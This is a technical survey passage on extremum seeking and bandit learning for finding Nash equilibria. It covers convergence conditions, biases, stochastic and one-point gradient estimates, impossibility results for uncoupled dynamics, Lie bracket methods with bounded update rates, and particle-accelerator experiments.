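Its only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), and H has eigenvalues 1 and −3. The negative eigenvalue makes the difference between the two actions shrink to zero, but the positive one drives their average away from zero.

If both players use a = 0.1 and k = 20, their rates k a²/2 equal 0.1. If the players each start at 0.1, they reach 1 after about 23 seconds on average and then keep accelerating. Changing the gains or amplitudes can't prevent this growth, because it multiplies the rows of H by positive numbers, so the determinant stays negative and one eigenvalue stays positive.

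The players also get no warning from their payoffs as they move away from the Nash equilibrium. Each earns nothing at the equilibrium and 1.5u² when both actions equal u, so both earn more the farther they go. Leaving is therefore a failure only if the goal was for them to find the equilibrium.

More information wouldn't bring the players back to the equilibrium. Player 1's best response to u_2 is 2u_2, and player 2's best response to u_1 is 2u_1, so players who jump to their best responses double their actions every round. In *Relaxation Techniques and Asynchronous Algorithms for On-Line Computation of Non-Cooperative Equilibria*, Başar calls an equilibrium stable if this kind of adjustment leads back to it after any deviation, and notes that not every Nash equilibrium is stable. Extremum seeking has a similar limitation, which comes from gradient play.

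### Bias when payoffs are not quadratic

With non-quadratic payoffs, a game can have several isolated equilibria. Frihauf, Krstic and Başar (2010), in *Nash equilibrium seeking for games with non-quadratic payoffs*, guarantee convergence to a given stable equilibrium only from starting points around it. Near that equilibrium, the matrix of second derivatives takes the place of H. The 2012 paper gives the same reason for not claiming semi-global convergence. When a game has several equilibria, the players can't reach the same one from every starting point.

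The players also stop slightly off target. To see by how much, extend the expansion of J_i to third order and average again. With suitable frequencies, the result is

dû_i/dt = (k_i a_i²/2) [∂J_i/∂u_i + (a_i²/8) ∂³J_i/∂u_i³ + Σ_{j≠i} (a_j²/4) ∂³J_i/∂u_i∂u_j²],

plus smaller terms. The players come to rest where the bracket is zero, which in general isn't where the slope ∂J_i/∂u_i is zero.

The correction with a_i² also appears with a single player, when one side of a peak is steeper than the other. The sum over j appears only with multiple players, because it comes from the other players' perturbations. When amplitudes and derivatives are equal, each of these perturbations contributes twice as much as the player's own.

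A small example isolates this effect. Let

J_1 = −½u_1² + u_1u_2²,  J_2 = −½u_2².

The equilibrium is (0, 0). Player 2's estimate settles at 0, but its action keeps oscillating between −a_2 and a_2, so u_2² averages a_2²/2. Player 1's estimate therefore settles at a_2²/2, which is 0.02 when a_2 = 0.2. Player 1 cannot remove this offset by shrinking its own perturbation.

A constant action of 0.02 is player 1's best reply to a rival whose action keeps swinging by 0.2, so player 1 hasn't made a measurement error here. The bias from other players' perturbations is partly a correct response to a slightly different game, in which all the players' actions keep moving. A player's own perturbation, however, causes bias because the player measures the average slope over an interval instead of the slope at one point.

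Biases also spread from player to player. If b_i stands for the two corrections in the bracket, the players' offsets δ_j satisfy, to leading order,

Σ_j H_ij δ_j = −b_i for every player i.

A player with a quadratic payoff can therefore end up off target because it responds to another player that is off target. As with a single player, halving all the amplitudes cuts these offsets to about a quarter of their size. The duopoly has no such bias because both profits are quadratic.

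### Payoffs that take time to settle, and limits on actions

The 2012 paper proves its non-quadratic result for payoffs that come from a dynamic system. The players' inputs drive a set of nonlinear differential equations with N inputs and N outputs. If all players held their inputs constant, output i would settle at J_i(u). These settled values are the payoffs that define the game, but the players measure the outputs before they settle.

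The three separate speeds of the single-player theory are harder to arrange with many players. All N frequencies must fit below the system's limit, so some must lie close together, and learning must also be slow compared with the gaps between them. Frihauf and colleagues assume that the outputs respond without a pure delay. Designs from 2015 onwards compensate for such delays.

They also ran a numerical example with non-quadratic payoffs, in which the predicted biases appeared. Because actions had to stay within a closed and bounded set, they added projection, which stops the update from carrying an action across the boundary. They describe this as the first use of extremum seeking with projection. An equilibrium on the boundary requires projection because a player's payoff may still have a non-zero slope pointing outwards there.

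### A continuum of players

In a large market, no single participant moves the price much. Economists have modelled this since the 1960s with a continuum of players, one for each point x between 0 and 1, so that a single player has no effect on the total. To use extremum seeking in such a game, a player only needs to see how its perturbation affects its own payoff, even though the perturbation changes nothing that anyone else can detect. Frihauf stresses in *Nash equilibrium seeking in noncooperative games and multi-agent deployment to planar curves* that a player can find its equilibrium action from its own payoff even in a game whose outcome it cannot affect.

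In their 2011 paper, Frihauf and colleagues prove local convergence for two kinds of quadratic payoff. In the first, the others matter only through a weighted total:

J(x) = −c(x)u(x)² + d(x)u(x) ∫p(y)u(y)dy + q(x)u(x) + terms that player x cannot influence.

Each player uses the same update rule as before. The average system follows each player's slope, and the theorem requires

c(x) > ½ (∫d(y)²dy)^½ (∫p(y)²dy)^½ for every x.

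Like diagonal dominance, this condition limits the other players' influence relative to the curvature of a player's own payoff. The second kind of payoff, −u(x)² + 2u(x)∫r(x, y)u(y)dy, gives each pair of players its own coupling r(x, y). Every player's action is zero at equilibrium, and the condition is that ∫r(x, y)²dy stays below a bound less than one for all x.

The frequency conditions are much looser than in a finite game. Players may share a frequency, or use exactly twice another player's frequency, as long as those who do make up a negligible part of the continuum. According to a talk abstract published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2010), each player in a finite game needs a separate frequency, whereas countably many players in a continuum can use the same one. This works because their perturbations contribute nothing to the integral.

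A finite market comes close to this if each player's influence on the others is of order 1/N. In a market of a thousand firms, two that share a frequency then disturb each other about a thousandth as much as two firms in a duopoly would. If half the market shares one frequency and phase, however, the disturbances add up and don't fade as the market grows. The talk's abstract proposes energy trading by households with plug-in hybrid cars as an application. If those households all bought the same controller with the same factory settings, their disturbances would add up in the same way.

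Frihauf and colleagues tested the theorem on a price game. A firm's sales depend on its own price, on a weighted total of all prices and on the customers' resistance R(x) to buying from it. They set S = 100, marginal costs of 20 + 5 sin(4πx) and R(x) = 1 + cos(2πx)/4. The equilibrium prices are then

u∗(x) = 25√15 + 20 + 2.5 sin(4πx),

which range from about 114 to 119. The convergence condition holds with room to spare: c(x) is at least 0.8 and the right-hand side is about 0.53.

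The simulation replaced the continuum with 1,001 firms. Each had a random gain between 1 and 5, amplitude between 0.1 and 0.2, and frequency between 30 and 60 radians per second. The firms' prices started scattered around 100 and had converged to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium by 400 seconds.

With that many firms, the perturbations largely cancel when averaged. Once the 1,001 sine waves have drifted out of step, their average has a typical size of about 0.003, compared with 0.1 for a single firm's perturbation. Each firm therefore faces a nearly steady market, even though every price is moving.

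The guaranteed rate for this game is much slower than the simulated one. The theorem's bound uses the smallest k a² in the population, which can be as low as 0.01, while the average is 0.07. If some draws fall at the ends of the ranges, the bound guarantees only a drop of about 18% in mean squared error after 400 seconds, apart from the residual terms.

In the simulation, the firms probably filtered out the constant part of their profits before demodulation, a step that the paper's equations leave out. Profits are around 9,000, so under the update rule alone a typical firm's estimate would have a ripple of roughly 90, but the plotted prices move smoothly between 95 and 120. Without a filter, the firms would have needed far higher frequencies or much lower gains to get the same smooth result.

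## Random perturbations and the link to bandit learning, from 2010

The 2012 proofs assume that players measure their payoffs exactly, and their players never stop oscillating. Stanković, Johansson and Stipanović (2010), in *Distributed seeking of Nash equilibria in mobile sensor networks*, added random noise to every measurement and proved that the players still converge to an equilibrium with probability one. They kept the sine waves, but others replaced them with random signals. This brought extremum seeking close to bandit learning, a branch of machine learning in which players choose in rounds and see only the payoff of the choice they made.

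### Shrinking sine waves

In discrete time, with steps k = 1, 2, …, player i's rule in payoff form and without filters is

u_i(k) = û_i(k) + α_i(k) cos(ω_i k),

û_i(k+1) = û_i(k) + ε_i(k) cos(ω_i k) [J_i(u(k)) + n_i(k)],

where n_i is the measurement noise. Both the gain ε_i and the amplitude α_i shrink over time. On average, the estimate moves by ½ ε_i α_i ∂J_i/∂u_i per step.

In *Distributed Mobility and Power Control*, Stanković and Johansson (2011) require p > ½, q > 0 and p + q ≤ 1 for convergence when the gain shrinks as k^(−p) and the amplitude as k^(−q). The condition p + q ≤ 1 makes the steps ε_i α_i add up to infinity, so the shrinking steps can't stop the players before they converge. The condition p > ½ gives the squared gains a finite sum, so accumulated noise doesn't keep moving the estimates forever. The condition q > 0 makes the oscillation vanish.

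The players also need distinct frequencies between 0 and π radians per step. They don't have to avoid the longer list of frequency combinations forbidden by the sinusoidal theorems, because the errors those combinations cause shrink with the amplitudes. The last requirement is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the equilibrium that decreases along the average motion from every point except the equilibrium.

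Under these conditions the actions converge almost surely (with probability one) to the equilibrium itself, not just to a neighbourhood of it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. A rough calculation suggests that noise leaves a squared error of order ε/α, or k^(−(p−q)), while the perturbation adds α², or k^(−2q). By this estimate, the squared error shrinks fastest when p = ¾ and q = ¼, where it is of order k^(−1/2) if the initial gains are large enough. By step 10,000, however, the players respond to a slope only a ten-thousandth as strongly as at the start, so they would barely adjust if the game changed.

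Stanković and Johansson tested the scheme on five radio links that interfere with each other. Each link chooses its transmission power to minimise a cost equal to the price of that power minus a term for its data rate. All five started at the same power and settled within 100 steps, despite noise with a variance of 2. The link with the most interference ended up with the lowest power, because the interference made additional power not worth its price. To speed up convergence, the researchers stopped the gains and amplitudes from falling below 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover this change, and from about step 46 the floor made up more than half of the gain.

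Their convergence proof for this game also has a gap. They use the sum of squared errors as the Lyapunov function and infer from diagonal dominance that this sum always falls. Diagonal dominance doesn't guarantee that, as the game with curvatures −1 and −10 in the first section shows. The conclusion still holds if a high enough even power replaces the squares.

### Sensors that move

The main application was to mobile sensors, whose actions are their positions. Stanković, Johansson and Stipanović developed it in *Distributed seeking of nash equilibria with applications to mobile sensor networks* (2012), where each sensor measures only its own cost, with noise. The designer chooses the costs so that the equilibrium solves a shared task. The simulations cover four tasks:

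- connectivity, where sensors stay in contact with their neighbours
- formation, where they take up a set pattern
- rendezvous, where they meet
- coverage, where they spread out over an area

A sensor can't jump to a new position, so the scheme has to suit the way the sensor moves. The paper treats three kinds of vehicle. A velocity-actuated vehicle controls its speed in each direction, and a force-actuated one controls its acceleration. A unicycle drives forwards and turns but can't slide sideways. *Discrete time extremum seeking by autonomous vehicles in a stochastic environment* had already proved convergence with probability one for a single vehicle of each kind.

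A vehicle's position lags the perturbation that the controller adds, and the length of the lag depends on the vehicle model. If the controller adds a slow sine wave to the vehicle's velocity, the position follows about a quarter of a cycle later. If it adds the wave to the acceleration, the position follows about half a cycle later, and demodulating with the original wave would give a slope with the wrong sign. The controller therefore shifts the phase of the demodulating wave to match the lag.

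Stanković and Johansson also let robots choose positions in a communication network. Each robot's cost rises as it moves away from a reference point and falls as its links to its neighbours improve. The robot needs to know only this cost, not its own position or the positions of the others.

### Random signals instead of sine waves

Liu and Krstic (2011), in *Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with General Nonlinear Payoffs*, removed the need for distinct frequencies. Each player perturbs its action with its own random signal, such as the sine of a quantity that wanders at random and keeps returning towards zero. If the signals are independent and symmetric around zero, the average of μ_i μ_j is zero for any two players, and so is the average of any product of three perturbations. The average system is

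dû_i/dt = k_i s_i ∂J_i/∂u_i,

where s_i is the mean square of player i's perturbation, which for a sine wave is a_i²/2.

Independent random signals are easier to arrange than a list of different frequencies. Households that buy the same controller with the same factory settings would no longer disturb each other, provided that the controllers don't share a random seed. But random signals take longer to cancel than sine waves. The average product of two random ±1 signals shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws, so about 1% remains after 10,000 draws. For two sine waves with different frequencies, the average product shrinks as one over the elapsed time.

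The stability guarantee is weaker than the one for sine waves. If the players start close enough to a stable equilibrium, their error decays exponentially to a small residual over some period of time. As the random signals speed up, the probability of this approaches one and the period grows without limit. At any given speed, the theorem still allows for the possibility that the random signals could eventually drive the players away from the equilibrium.

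*On The Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm* (2012) keeps the sine waves but lets the payoffs depend on a random state. In *Discrete-time Stochastic Extremum Seeking*, Liu and Krstić study the random-signal method in discrete time with measurement noise.

### The one-point estimate

Tang and colleagues describe the sinusoidal scheme as a continuous-time version of simultaneous-perturbation methods, which perturb all the inputs at once and estimate slopes from the result. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, gave each player such a method, following earlier single-agent work by Spall and by Flaxman and colleagues. With a single real-valued action, player i draws z_i = 1 or −1 with equal probability and plays û_i + δz_i. Its slope estimate is

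(1/δ) z_i J_i(û + δz).

The corresponding quantity in extremum seeking is

(2/a_i) sin(ω_i t) J_i(û + μ).

Both are the perturbation times the payoff, divided by the mean square of the perturbation. The Gaussian rule of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour has the same form.

| Rule | Perturbation μ_i | Mean square | Slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremum seeking | a_i sin(ω_i t) | a_i²/2 | 2μ_i J_i / a_i² |
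| Bravo and colleagues | δ or −δ at random | δ² | μ_i J_i / δ² |
| Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | Gaussian with standard deviation σ | σ² | μ_i J_i / σ² |

For an action with d components, Bravo and colleagues draw a random direction of length one and multiply the estimate by d.

A single-player example shows how perturbation size affects the one-point estimate. The function is f(u) = −(u − 2)², and its true slope at û = 0 is 4.

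| δ | The two possible estimates | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −16.2 and 24.2 | 4 | 20.2 |
| 0.02 | −196 and 204 | 4 | 200 |

The mean is exact because f is quadratic. For other functions it's off by about δ² f'''/6, close to the sinusoidal scheme's error of a² f'''/8. (Bravo and colleagues assume less smoothness and allow a bias of order δ.) Shrinking δ reduces the bias but makes the variance grow as 1/δ². To reduce the standard error to 0.4, a tenth of the slope, a player would have to average about 2,500 estimates at δ = 0.2 and 250,000 at δ = 0.02.

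Nearly all of this variance comes from the level of the payoff, which is about −4 and is unrelated to the slope. In extremum seeking, the level causes only ripple because the sine wave cancels it over every full cycle. Measurement noise doesn't cancel this way, and under both methods its effect on the slope estimate grows as the amplitude shrinks. A one-point player can remove most of the variance by subtracting a recent average payoff. In the example, adding 4 to each payoff turns the estimates at δ = 0.2 into 3.8 and 4.2. The high-pass filter in classic extremum seeking serves the same purpose.

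A single agent could avoid the problem by measuring the payoff on both sides of û and taking the difference. Bravo and colleagues rule this out for games because the other players may have changed their actions between the two measurements.

### How fast bandit players converge

In the method of Bravo and colleagues, each player adds γ_n times its slope estimate to û_i in round n and stays far enough inside its allowed range to leave room for the perturbation. If the game satisfies Rosen's condition, the actions converge to the equilibrium with probability one, provided that γ_n and δ_n shrink to zero and

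Σγ_n = ∞,  Σγ_n δ_n < ∞,  Σγ_n²/δ_n² < ∞.

In the noisy sinusoidal scheme, ε_i α_i corresponds to γ and α_i to δ. The first and last conditions then become Σε_i α_i = ∞ and Σε_i² < ∞, both of which Stanković and Johansson require. The middle condition keeps the total bias finite.

Bravo and colleagues also prove a rate for strongly monotone games. The expected squared distance between the players' actions and the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). Apart from constants, their bound after n rounds is

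1/(nδ²) + δ,

from variance and bias, and δ = n^(−1/3) balances the two terms.

In *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021) proved a faster convergence rate for the same algorithm. They treat the players as following unbiased slope estimates in a slightly different game, in which everyone's payoffs are averaged over the perturbations. The equilibrium of that game lies within a distance of order δ from the original, so the bias adds only a term of order δ² to the squared distance. Balancing this bias against the variance of the estimates now gives δ = n^(−1/4) and a rate of n^(−1/2). Their proof also assumes that the second derivatives of the payoffs don't change too abruptly.

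Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, reached a rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, without that assumption. Their players perturb by different amounts in different directions, depending on how close the edge of the allowed set is. The exponent can't be improved in general, because Shamir proved in 2013 that even a single agent, which is a game with one player, can't do better with noisy payoffs.

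At this rate, players need about 100 times as many rounds to cut the expected squared distance to a tenth, compared with 1,000 times as many at a rate of n^(−1/3). Players who receive noisy slopes directly can achieve a rate of 1/n, so they need only ten times as many.

A better exponent does not always give a smaller error in a short run. Lin and colleagues compared their algorithm with that of Bravo and colleagues in 16 simulated markets where firms choose quantities. After 1,000 rounds, Lin and colleagues' algorithm had the smaller average error in only seven of the markets. It also takes more computing time per round, because each update requires solving a small optimisation problem.

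*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) proved that the n^(−1/2) rate for strongly monotone games holds with high probability as well as on average. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) derived the first convergence rates for strongly monotone games in which linear constraints link the players' actions.

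### Merely monotone games

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's 2019 rule also works in merely monotone games, where plain gradient play may cycle forever. Each player draws its action from a Gaussian distribution, updates the mean with the one-point estimate, and adds a small pull towards zero that makes the game strongly monotone. As the pull fades, the modified game's equilibrium moves towards an equilibrium of the original game. If the pull fades slowly enough for the players to keep up, the means converge almost surely.

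The theorem gives no convergence rate. With the suggested settings, the pull fades as t^(−1/27), so slowly that after a million rounds it still has 60% of its initial strength. The theorem's conditions allow faster fading, but it must stay slower than t^(−1/6). The conditions also require payoffs to grow at most linearly for large actions, which excludes the standard circling example, whose payoffs contain the product (u_1 − 2)(u_2 + 3).

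Dong and colleagues give a convergence rate of T^(−1/4) after T rounds for monotone games, and T^(−1/6) when payoffs are linear in the player's own action. For the first rate, they measure error with a function that can't curve more than the players' payoffs do. Where the payoffs curve very little, this error can be small even far from the equilibrium.

Recent results show that players in two-player zero-sum games can learn faster when they see the opponent's actions. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), when players see only their own payoffs, the best possible rate for the actions themselves is t^(−1/3) on average and t^(−1/4) with high probability. These rates measure the players' remaining incentive to deviate, not their distance from equilibrium. If each player also sees the other's action, the paper's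 algorithm achieves t^(−1/2) with high probability. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the payoff-only case to general convex action sets.

### What each field leaves out

Bandit theorems hold for noisy payoffs and give explicit convergence rates from any starting point in the allowed set, whereas extremum seeking theorems for games mostly give local or semi-global guarantees with unspecified tuning. But the bandit rates depend on some knowledge of the game. The rate of Bravo and colleagues requires a step size above a threshold set by the strength of monotonicity, and the algorithm of Lin and colleagues uses that strength directly, together with a bound on the payoffs.

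Bandit learning can also protect a player whose rivals don't follow the same rule. A player's regret is the total payoff it lost by not playing the best fixed action in hindsight. Lin and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows only as √T, even if an adversary picks a new payoff function every round, as long as each function is smooth and strongly concave. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero. By contrast, the extremum seeking theorems assume that every player follows the scheme.

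Extremum seeking has the advantage when payoffs come from a physical system. The bandit results above assume that each round's payoff depends only on that round's actions, while the control proofs allow for a plant whose state carries over. The control proofs also cover continuous time, whereas Bravo and colleagues left open whether their results hold when players don't update simultaneously.

Extremum seeking with fixed gains and amplitudes can keep following a slowly moving equilibrium, but the players' actions keep oscillating. Bandit players gradually lose this ability as they shrink their steps. Dong and colleagues do analyse games that change over time, but their bounds get worse the more the equilibrium moves.

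### Games with a finite list of actions

A player who must choose between three roads has no slope to measure. Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, designed rules for such cases. In the simplest rule, for players who share the same payoff, each player remembers a baseline action and the payoff it gave. The player usually repeats the baseline, but occasionally tries another action at random and adopts it if the payoff is higher.

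The paper's other rules cover weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of improvements by one player at a time leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. If the players experiment rarely enough, they are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired at any sufficiently late time, though they still leave it occasionally to experiment. Players who use extremum seeking experiment constantly, but only with small changes. Small changes suit continuous actions, but they can't reveal a better action on the far side of a dip in the payoff, as a random trial can.

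*Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) notes that a related rule by Marden and Shamma also requires memory. Their rule is for potential games, in which one common function tracks every player's gains.

### A limit on uncoupled rules

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a limit on what players can achieve when they know only their own payoffs. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's motion may depend on everyone's current actions and on its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions:

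du_i/dt = F_i(u; J_i).

They proved that no smooth rule of this form leads to the Nash equilibrium in every finite game where players choose probabilities for their actions, even among games with only one equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that a player who mixes between actions at equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so any other mixture of them is also a best response to the others' equilibrium play. In the games that Hart and Mas-Colell construct, a change in the other players' payoffs can turn a nearby mixture into the equilibrium. Player i's rule doesn't depend on those payoffs, so player i has to stand still at all these mixtures. Small changes in player i's own action therefore don't affect its motion, and the Jacobian matrix of the dynamics has only zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues then sum to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

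The theorem applies to the average system of extremum seeking, which is uncoupled because player i follows the slope of its own payoff at everyone's current estimates. When the players' actions are probabilities, each player's expected payoff is linear in its own action, so the diagonal of H is zero and gradient play can't be exponentially stable, as in the circling example.

Strictly concave payoffs escape the original proof because each player has only one best response. A similar argument still works for the two-player quadratic games with couplings b and c. Suppose that a smooth uncoupled rule converges exponentially in all of them that have a unique equilibrium:

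1. Player 1 must stand still wherever its own slope is zero, because some payoff function for player 2 would make that point the equilibrium. Near (0, 0), its motion is therefore k_1 times its slope, where k_1 may depend on b but not on c. The same holds for player 2, with a factor k_2 that may depend only on c.
2. Both factors must be positive, because either player may face a rival whose payoff ignores it, and then only a positive factor gives convergence.
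3. The determinant of the dynamics is k_1 k_2 (1 − bc). If bc > 1, it's negative and the equilibrium repels the players.

No rule of this kind can therefore stabilise the runaway game with b = c = 2 if it also works against rivals who ignore the player. Choosing k_1 = −1 and k_2 = 2 would stabilise the game, but player 1 would have to move against its own slope, and it can't tell from its own payoff function when to do that. Step 3 never applies to strongly monotone games, because they always have bc < 1, so the positive results for them are consistent with the theorem.

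The theorem covers only deterministic rules without memory or explicit dependence on time. Extremum seeking depends on time through its perturbations, so strictly speaking the theorem applies only to the average system. But if the average system moves away from an equilibrium exponentially, the players also move away from it when their perturbations are small and fast. The theorem does not cover the rules of Marden and colleagues, which use memory and random trials.

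## Bounded update rates and the choice between two equilibria, from 2011

The game proofs described so far average the update equations over the perturbations. *Lie Bracket Approximation of Extremum Seeking Systems*, by Dürr, Stanković and colleagues (2011; final version in *Automatica*, 2013), developed a second method, which treats the perturbations as steering inputs. It suits a form of extremum seeking in which a player's action can never change faster than a preset speed. Researchers have since used the method to show that two players running the same equations can reach different equilibria, depending on how fast each one learns.

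### How fast oscillations add up to slow motion

A car can't slide sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by combining moves. A simple robot that can drive forwards and backwards and turn on the spot can do the same. If it drives forward 0.1 metres, turns left by 0.1 radians, reverses 0.1 metres and turns right by 0.1 radians, it ends up facing its original direction, about 0.01 metres to the right of where it started.

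The Lie bracket measures this leftover motion. If f(x) and g(x) are the velocities of two available motions when the system is in state x, their bracket is

[f, g] = (∂g/∂x) f − (∂f/∂x) g.

A system that follows f, g, −f and −g in turn, each for a short time ε, ends up displaced by about ε²[f, g]. For the robot, f is driving and g is turning, and the bracket points directly to the right.

Halving every move cuts the sideways shift to a quarter, so the robot needs four times as many manoeuvres per second to keep the same sideways speed. The same trade-off holds for two inputs that oscillate smoothly:

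dx/dt = f(x) √ω cos(ωt) + g(x) √ω sin(ωt).

The oscillation within each cycle has a size of order 1/√ω, and the net drift per cycle is of order 1/ω. There are ω/2π cycles per second, so the drift has the same speed at any high frequency, while the oscillation shrinks as ω grows. In the limit, x follows dz/dt = ½[f, g](z).

To turn this into extremum seeking, Dürr and colleagues let the payoff J set the size of the second input:

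du/dt = α √ω cos(ωt) + J(u) √ω sin(ωt).

Here f is the constant α and g is J(u), so the bracket is αJ'(u) and the slow motion is gradient ascent at the rate α/2. This is the classic single-player scheme with amplitude a = α/√ω and gain k = ω/α, and the classic formula ½ka² gives the same rate. Only the scaling is different, because the perturbation shrinks as ω rises and the gain grows to compensate. The inputs grow with √ω, so classical averaging doesn't apply directly, but Dürr and colleagues show that it applies after an integration by parts.

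They prove that if the bracket system converges from every starting point, the real system converges semi-globally to a neighbourhood that shrinks as ω grows. They also point out that the theory gives no systematic way to choose ω.

Convergence can be slow when the extremum is flatter than a parabola. For J = −u⁴, the distance to the maximum in the Lie bracket system shrinks only as 1/√t. *Extremum Seeking with High-Order Lie Bracket Approximations* (Grushkovskaya and Eisa, 2025) restores exponential convergence for such functions with inputs that produce motion along Lie brackets of Lie brackets.

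### Vehicles in potential games

Dürr and colleagues applied the method to groups of vehicles whose payoffs form a potential game, which means that a single function F satisfies ∂J_i/∂u_i = ∂F/∂u_i for every player i. When each player climbs its own payoff, they all climb F, so they can't cycle. If the only stationary points of F are its maxima, and F falls without limit far from them, the vehicles converge semi-globally.

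The frequencies only have to differ and have rational ratios. In a simulation with three vehicles, Dürr and colleagues used ω, 2ω and 3ω, a choice that the 2012 theorem for quadratic games rules out. The errors from such combinations are proportional to the perturbation amplitudes, which vanish here as ω grows. The vehicles converged at ω = 10 and followed the bracket system more closely at ω = 100. The game was easy, however, because each vehicle's position shifted the others' payoffs but not their slopes, so no vehicle had a reason to react to another.

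The vehicles interact more in an earlier conference paper by Dürr, Stanković and Johansson, *Distributed Positioning of Autonomous Mobile Sensors with Application to Coverage Control*. Sensors spread out over an area to detect events, and each sensor's payoff is the number of events that it alone detects. When one sensor moves, its payoff and the total number of events detected by the group change by the same amount, so the group's total is the potential function. The sensors don't need to know where events are likely or how well they can detect them, but they must compare detections with their neighbours. In simulation, the sensors diverged when they all used the same frequency.

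### A cap on speed

In the schemes above, the measured payoff multiplies a sine wave, so a large payoff makes the action or the estimate move quickly. According to *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, a 2013 paper on tuning particle beams introduced a form without this problem. For a player who minimises a cost J, it is

du/dt = √(αω) cos(ωt + kJ(u)).

A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the action never moves faster than √(αω), however large or noisy the measured cost is. *Phase space exchange-based bunch compression with reduced CSR effects*, a 2018 paper on accelerator design, gives the same reason for the bound, which is that the unknown function enters only as the argument of a bounded function.

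The cost still affects the player's action u because it changes the timing of the oscillation. Suppose the cost rises with u. While u increases, kJ also increases, so the phase ωt + kJ advances faster and the upward half of the swing ends early. While u decreases, the phase advances more slowly and the downward half lasts longer, so u drifts down over each full swing.

The Lie bracket gives the speed of this drift. Expanding the cosine yields

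du/dt = √(αω) [cos(kJ) cos(ωt) − sin(kJ) sin(ωt)],

so f = √α cos(kJ) and g = −√α sin(kJ). Their bracket is

[f, g] = −αk J' cos²(kJ) − αk J' sin²(kJ) = −αk J'.

The average system is half of this:

du/dt = −(αk/2) ∂J/∂u.

For the cost J = (u − 2)² with α = 0.04, k = 5 and ω = 100, the average error shrinks at 0.2 per second, as in the single-player example with a = 0.2 and k = 5. The action swings by √(α/ω) = 0.02 and never moves faster than 2 units per second. In the classic scheme, a player who starts 20 units from the optimum measures a cost of 400, and its estimate moves at up to 400 units per second. In the bounded scheme, adding a constant to the cost only shifts the phase, so it causes no extra ripple and the player doesn't need a high-pass filter.

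The cap slows the player down far from the optimum. At a distance of 20, the player at first moves steadily downhill at about 0.5 units per second, whereas the average formula gives 4 units per second, twice the cap. At the slower speed, the cost falls by ω/k = 20 per second, just fast enough to cancel the growth of ωt and hold the phase constant. The player takes about 19 seconds to come within 5 units of the optimum, compared with 7 seconds in the average system.

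### Tests on particle accelerators

Accelerator operators have reason to want both properties. Sudden changes of setting can damage equipment, and the best settings drift with temperature and wear.

Scheinker, Hirlaender and colleagues (2020), in *Online Multi-Objective Particle Accelerator Optimization of the AWAKE Electron Beam Line*, tested the bounded scheme at CERN. In their first test, which had a single objective, the scheme adjusted ten steering magnets to minimise the distance between the electron beam's path and a target path. It converged within 30 steps despite large fluctuations in beam energy.

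The second test is closer to a game because it used two loops, each with its own quantity to minimize. One loop adjusted five magnets near the electron source to make the beam narrower at the far end. This also pushed the beam off course, so the other loop, running about three times faster, kept adjusting the steering magnets to bring it back. According to *Advanced Control Methods for Particle Accelerators (ACM4PA) 2019 Workshop Report* (2020), the work at CERN took one week.

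The two loops reduced the beam size by more than twice as much as earlier tuning had. They also seem to have lost part of the beam, which neither cost function penalised. Scheinker and colleagues describe the task as multi-objective optimisation and combine the two cost functions in a weighted sum. They do not define an equilibrium between the loops or check whether the loops reached one.

In a more recent test at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) adjusted seven settings with a single objective, to reduce the total reading of 88 beam-loss monitors (*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*). For the first 50 steps they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past measurements to choose the next settings. They used bounded extremum seeking for the remaining 150.

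Beam loss fell by about 25% in all six runs, each of which started from a different statistical model. In two of them, by step 50, Bayesian optimisation had increased the loss, so the whole improvement came from extremum seeking. Leon and colleagues could run each variant only once because time on the accelerator was short. They started with Bayesian optimisation because it can use simulations and past measurements to find a promising region quickly. In their simulations with periodic drift, extremum seeking alone first moved in the wrong direction but later recovered.

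*Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (2023) describes another hardware test, in which the controller tuned an accelerator's low-energy beam transport section under a safety constraint. None of these experiments tested convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

### Bounded rates in quadratic games

Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Lie-Bracket Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Bounded Update Rates for Noncooperative Games*, gave each player in a quadratic game the bounded scheme. Their players maximise payoffs, so the sign of k changes:

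du_i/dt = √(α_i ω_i) cos(ω_i t − k_i J_i).

The average system is gradient play with rates α_i k_i/2, and the theorem assumes diagonal dominance, as in the 2012 paper. If the players start close enough to the equilibrium and their frequencies are high enough, they converge exponentially to a neighbourhood of it.

Rodrigues and colleagues write the size of this neighbourhood as O(1/ω), but the result they rely on implies only that it tends to zero. The actions swing by √(α_i/ω_i), so halving the remaining error requires quadrupling the frequency, not doubling it.

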